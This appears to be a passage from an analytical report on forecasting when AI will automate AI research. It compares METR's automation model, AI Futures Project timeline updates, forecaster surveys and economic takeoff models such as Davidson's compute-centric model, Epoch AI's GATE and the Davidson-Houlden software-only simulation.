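AI can do a share f of research tasks. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100 per cent. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at 99 per cent automation their labour goes 100 times as far. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute matter.

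The feedback in this model is fairly weak. In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.2, so making human labour 100 times as productive raises research output less than threefold. Compute contributes more of the growth. METR assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

A rough calculation shows that the date of 99 per cent automation depends little on acceleration. With METR's inputs at the middle of their ranges, effective compute must grow about 2 million-fold from its January 2026 level to reach that point. METR assumes that in January 2026 efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If that pace continued, AI would reach 99 per cent in autumn 2031. The full model gives a slightly later date because chip supply slows and ideas get harder to find, and automation makes up for only part of this.

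The forecast therefore depends on years of rapid growth in chips, not on a software intelligence explosion. It is also about AI research, and AI could do 99 per cent of that without being able to do most other jobs. METR considers the model conservative because it assumes that AI never automates all research and cannot make up for slow human tasks by doing more of the others. Setting β to 0.9, close to the top of METR's range, moves the date only to 2034. But the inputs are educated guesses, and METR doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because there was little automation before 2025.

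METR also criticised the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one parameter, which could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, and is separate from the assumption about research feedback.

For AI's time horizon to grow from one hour to one working year, it must double about 11 times. If every doubling takes four months, that takes 3.7 years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it takes 2.3 years. If each takes 10 per cent longer instead, it takes 6.2 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree about research feedback and still disagree by years about when AI will automate coding.

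### Revisions before METR's assessment of Anthropic

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that continued, the scenario's one-year step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which would move this period to roughly August 2027 to December 2028. This adjustment slows the scenario but keeps its assumptions about feedback. Progress in 2025 was a poor test of those assumptions because AI did not yet do much of the research.

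The forecasters then moved their dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. None of these reasons involved stronger feedback.

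By August the group had two more ways to date the automated coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the uplift method. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. This gives 21 months, or May 2028. With the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's April survey, the date would be September 2027. With an uplift of only 1.2 it would be May 2029, and with a doubling time of 10 months it would be early 2030. The doubling time affects the date most, and the forecasters took it largely from staff surveys and researchers' impressions. The simple formula includes no feedback beyond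 what has already shaped the trend.

In August, their overall forecasts for the automated coder combined several methods and assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
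| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters largely share a model, but their 90 per cent dates differ by up to 40 years. In the update that gave these dates, they also changed the model to account for the training a company must do before it can use better software. This change made very fast accelerations less likely.

### The November revision

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled changed these forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November 2026 that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Such an AI would complete the model's second stage and make human researchers unnecessary. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35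 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They took METR's report to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's estimates if AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Even the August version of Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had estimated overall progress at only 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

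The table shows the dates their methods gave for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date | Assumption about feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | No further acceleration |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 | No further acceleration |
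| Extend the growing uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more uplift than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | 2027 | Better software sustains an acceleration |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 | Automation keeps raising the pace |

Three of the methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 without any further acceleration. To reject the new forecast, someone who doubts that the feedback loop will strengthen would therefore also have to doubt that the recent trends are real, or that they can continue for another year or two. Feedback matters more for white-collar automation, which would have to follow a superhuman researcher within months to arrive before 2028.

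The February 2027 date seems the least reliable. It comes from selecting runs to which the model had assigned very low probability, and these may combine extreme inputs to fit a single number. In the median selected run, AI already matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, though the agents in those evaluations used models that were no longer the best by then. Also requiring that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because it rules out many of the runs in which automation advances fastest.

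If the low end of METR's range is right, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and forecasts based on 1.7 would start from too large a speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They were also not sure why their earlier model had been wrong.

Others revised their views too. Cotra calculated that simply compounding the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

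These revisions draw heavily on the same METR report, so they are not independent confirmations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about extreme risks from AI as a small world. It also quotes Cotra's view that the debate most urgently needs much more and better "concrete evidence".

The main evidence against the new dates comes from Naam, who compared forecasts with the length of real research tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam's comparison can't show whether Anthropic's research is following the forecasts, because the company has not released comparable data.

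### Asking forecasters directly

Survey respondents give their own estimates, so each answer can rest on a different view of how much automating AI research would speed up progress. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The first should more or less imply that the second is possible, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

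For METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records on general questions. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

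The question counted acceleration whether or not AI caused it. More chips would count, though both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They thought improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

The forecasters also answered the question assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about whether AI would become that capable than about what would happen if it did. Both still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, but the deadline was tight, since the two-year period had to start by the beginning of 2027.

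Most experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. There were only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so a different group could easily have produced different medians.

Past accuracy gives some reason to trust the experts more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But these forecasts mostly covered a period when people still did the important research, so a good record does not show who is right about full automation.

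### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Forethought. It gives no date for AGI. The closest it comes is a tentative extrapolation in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

That date comes from METR's time horizons, which Chan and colleagues say have doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months at first. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to three months of full-time work requires five doublings, or 15 months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier one. The extrapolation assumes the recent trend continues, with no extra boost from automation.

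Chan and colleagues include feedback in a second calculation, which produces their estimate that progress would reach a tenfold pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation averages estimates from three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

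This result depends heavily on λ as well as r. If λ were 0.6, the value that Davidson and Houlden use, and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 89 per cent as long as the last. Reaching a tenfold pace would then take about three years. Chan and colleagues use the calculation to illustrate how large the acceleration could be, and do not combine it with the mid-2028 extrapolation to make a forecast. To do so, they would need to know how long AI takes to get from completing months-long projects to doing every part of the research.

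## What economic models say about the dates

Many forecasts, including METR's simpler model, take growth in compute as given. An integrated model is meant to explain that growth. In it, AI that can do more work raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for chips and research that make AI more capable.

Forecasters now have to estimate how much output AI adds and how much of that output people invest, because the date depends on both.

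### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built his model in 2023, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of AI takeoff. It tracks one main quantity:

effective compute = spending on training × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Research improves both software and chips, and progress in each follows the Jones equation. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, including some in software and chip research.

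Davidson guessed that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 operations. Training AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times fewer. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, going from 20 to 100 per cent would take 5.7 years, and if it grew a hundredfold a year, 2 years. He thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold a year and could be as fast as a hundredfold.

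How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of research tasks it can do. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would do perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, AI's growing role in research cut the time it took to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5. His median for that period was three years, so without AI's help it would last roughly seven and a half. AGI would then arrive at least four and a half years later, and later still if AI also speeds up research before it reaches 20 per cent.

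How much training compute AGI needs also matters a great deal. The table gives Davidson's probabilities for the length of the step, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks | If AGI needs 10^36 operations | If AGI needs 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

AGI can arrive later even when the step from the 20 per cent milestone to AGI is shorter. When Davidson kept the requirement for AGI fixed and made this step two years shorter, AGI came three years later than before. The 20 per cent milestone must have come five years later than before, so AI started to help with research much later.

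Davidson assumed that spending would rise faster once investors recognised what AI was worth, but he did not model their decisions. He estimated that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, compared with annual spending of about $100 billion on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research. The incentive to invest would be enormous, but a company might capture only a small part of that value. He also left out the cost of data and assumed that displaced workers would move to other tasks immediately.

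Other users can get very different dates from the model. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the requirement to 3 × 10^29 operations and adjusted other inputs to match a scenario he had already written. The model then projected that AI would do 32 per cent of AI research tasks in 2026, with a singularity in mid-2028. Because he chose the inputs to fit his scenario, its output is not independent evidence for his dates. The 32 per cent figure is not far from Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research, though the two measure different things.

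### GATE and the price of investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the investment decision that Davidson left out. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner also divides the available compute between training AI and running it.

In the model, AI takes over tasks in order of difficulty. Tasks complement one another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.6 by default), so those that only people can do hold back output. If AI labour is unlimited on half of all tasks and displaced workers move to the other half, output triples before anyone builds more capital. With unlimited AI labour on 90 per cent of tasks, output rises 45-fold. If displaced workers can't move, output only doubles in the first case and rises tenfold in the second.

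The extra output reaches AI research only as money:

growth rate of A = constant × (research spending)^0.14 × A^(−0.32)

Epoch AI got the exponent of 0.14 by multiplying two estimates. One is a λ of 0.4 for research labour, based loosely on the chess program Stockfish. The other is 0.35, for how much research labour rises with spending. With an exponent of 0.14, a hundredfold larger budget makes software progress only 1.9 times as fast. If AI did the research and its labour rose in proportion to spending, the exponent would be 0.4 and progress would be 6.3 times as fast.

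GATE does not represent AI researchers separately. Epoch AI argues that total spending can represent both human and AI research, and suggests lowering the exponent to reflect a shortage of people. The model has no setting to turn research automation on or off, and no published run shows how the date of full automation would change without research automation.

Under default assumptions, doubling the existing stock of chips within a year costs ten times what it would without supply bottlenecks. Doubling that spending buys only 28 per cent more chips.

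GATE's default settings also limit what faster software research could achieve. Under these settings, full automation needs 10^36.5 operations of training, while the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. Letting models think for longer can replace about a 300-fold increase in training, leaving a 200 million-fold gap. The paper gives the default limit on software gains as 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another. Even at the higher limit, more and better chips would have to supply another 2,000-fold.

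The table converts this into years from the start of 2025. The figures are based on training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and software improving threefold a year until it reaches its limit. The last column shows what would happen if software reached its limit immediately. The ranges reflect the two limits on software.

| Operations needed for full automation | Software at today's pace | Software at its limit immediately |
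|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 4.2 years | 0–1.2 years |
| 10^36.5 | 7.3 years | 5.1–6.6 years |
| 10^41 | 12–13.5 years | 12–13.5 years |

These figures show how much the answer depends on two inputs, but they are not GATE's forecasts, because GATE's planner adjusts spending and its software progress slows as it approaches the limit. With the default requirement, even instant software research brings full automation forward by about two years at most. With the lowest requirement in Epoch AI's range, instant research could bring it forward by three or four years, and with the highest it makes no difference.

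Both inputs are very uncertain. Epoch AI calls the software limit highly speculative and allows values from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. The default requirement comes from comparisons with brains and evolution that Ajeya Cotra made in 2020, long before coding agents existed. GATE also leaves out data, which could make its dates too early, and technological progress outside AI, which could make its growth forecasts too low.

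### Research sectors that help each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model AI labour as a direct input to research and link several research sectors. Better software supplies more AI researchers to every sector, including chip research, and better chips run more of them. Higher output also finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

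Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite. This still happened when there were tasks AI could not yet do, provided that AI took them over fast enough. The paper gives no comparable date for partly automated software research, so the result does not show how much of the speed comes from automating it fully.

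Five per cent sounds too small to matter, but the high returns to chip research make it important. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, about the value for past chip research. The budget for chips stays constant, and AI labour grows with both software efficiency and computation per dollar. Give AI a weight in each kind of research, so that at a weight of 5 per cent, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.05 per cent. Progress accelerates in the long run if:

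(0.8 × AI's weight in software research) + (5 × AI's weight in chip research) > 1

| AI's weight in software research | AI's weight in chip research | Sum | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | slows |
| 100% | 5% | 1.05 | accelerates |
| 75% | 5% | 0.85 | slows |
| 75% | 10% | 1.10 | accelerates |

In this example, the acceleration disappears when AI's weight in software research drops to 75 per cent, but automating another 5 percentage points of chip research restores it. Progress would accelerate very slowly at a sum of 1.05, so a singularity within six years requires much stronger feedback. The example also ignores the time it takes to design and make new chips.

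Whether a model produces a singularity depends partly on the form of its equation. In the power-law equations that economists normally use, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord gives a counterexample in which A grows by A × log A per year. Its growth rate rises exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. The distinction may matter little for AGI, since either kind of growth could cover the remaining distance quickly.

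Ord also points out that models like this one describe only AI labour becoming cheaper, though companies could also use research to make AI more intelligent. The models are therefore something of a lower bound, and the six-year result may be too cautious in this respect.

### The software-only simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI has taken over all AI research, and holds compute constant from then on. It leaves out the economy and chip research. AI labour grows in proportion to software and combines with the fixed experiment compute at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.

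They define full automation as AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. With equal weights on labour and compute and λ at 0.6, software progress would be 900^0.3, or about 7.7, times as fast, close to their median of 8 for the initial speed-up. If compute had a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same calculation would give about 3.9.

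The other two inputs are r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limits of software, which ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The simulation repeatedly draws all three at random. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software. With compute fixed, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

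The table compares their results with a calculation that leaves out all feedback after the initial speed-up. The calculation uses their range of 2 to 32, with equal probability for each doubling.

| Progress compressed | Davidson and Houlden | If the initial pace never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years into 1 year or less | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years into 1 year or less | about 20% | 17% |
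| At least 3 years into 4 months or less | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years into 4 months or less | about 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, the results are almost the same with and without feedback, so the often-quoted 60 per cent mostly reflects the estimated size of the first jump and depends little on r. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. It nearly doubles the chance of three years' progress within four months, and ten years' progress in that time requires it.

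Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not trust its exact numbers. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They reached the same conclusion when they added retraining time or had AI take over research gradually. They roughly estimate a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

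### Why these models can disagree

The software-only simulation can't predict when AGI will arrive, because it starts after AI has automated AI research. A forecaster could accept a 60 per cent chance of a burst of progress and still expect it to begin decades from now. GATE, by contrast, has to model how AI comes to automate AI research and then every other job.

The models also disagree about how much software can contribute. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations. GATE's default for automating the whole economy is 10^36.5 operations, which is 8.5 orders of magnitude more. Better software could make up most or all of that difference if Davidson and Houlden are right about its limits. Under GATE's limit of four or five orders of magnitude, software would fall short, and full automation would have to wait for chips to make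 up the rest.

The software-only results are also conservative because they hold compute fixed. Forethought estimates a chance of about 65 per cent that better chip technology alone would sustain an acceleration, and about 80 per cent that making more chips would, compared with 50 per cent for better software. A model that includes all three can therefore show progress accelerating even when a software-only model shows it slowing down.

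### Broad automation or research

Some economists think broad automation matters more than automated research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics and found that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further and expect the main effects of AI to come from its use throughout the economy.

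The date of AGI depends on how much money AI brings in beforehand, because growth from fully automated production would come too late to affect it. With GATE's default settings, raising the automated share of tasks from 10 to 20 per cent increases output by about 21 per cent, even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks. If research budgets rose in proportion, software progress would be only 3 per cent faster.

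Investment can grow much faster than output because investors can pay for chips in advance. GATE starts with about $200 billion a year of spending on AI chips and data centres, which is about 0.2 per cent of world output of $110 trillion. Raising that share to 2 per cent would increase investment tenfold without any economic growth, but investors would have to believe in the returns. In the version of GATE that includes uncertainty, a planner who doubts that AI will ever do every task may invest less, which delays automation.

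This supports the claim that investment affects the date, but not the claim that AI must first spread through the economy. It also doesn't make automated research unimportant, since AI's help with research shortens the last step by a factor of 2.5 in Davidson's 2023 model, which already includes rising investment. In the linked-sector model, research and economic feedback can be strong enough together even if neither is alone.

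The case for broad automation is stronger if general ability requires data from ordinary workplaces, or if software has little room left to improve. So far, spending and AI's help with research have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. A period of level spending would provide better evidence. If AI progress kept its pace, automated research would probably be compensating for the lack of spending growth, whereas a slowdown would suggest that rising investment had driven most of the earlier progress.
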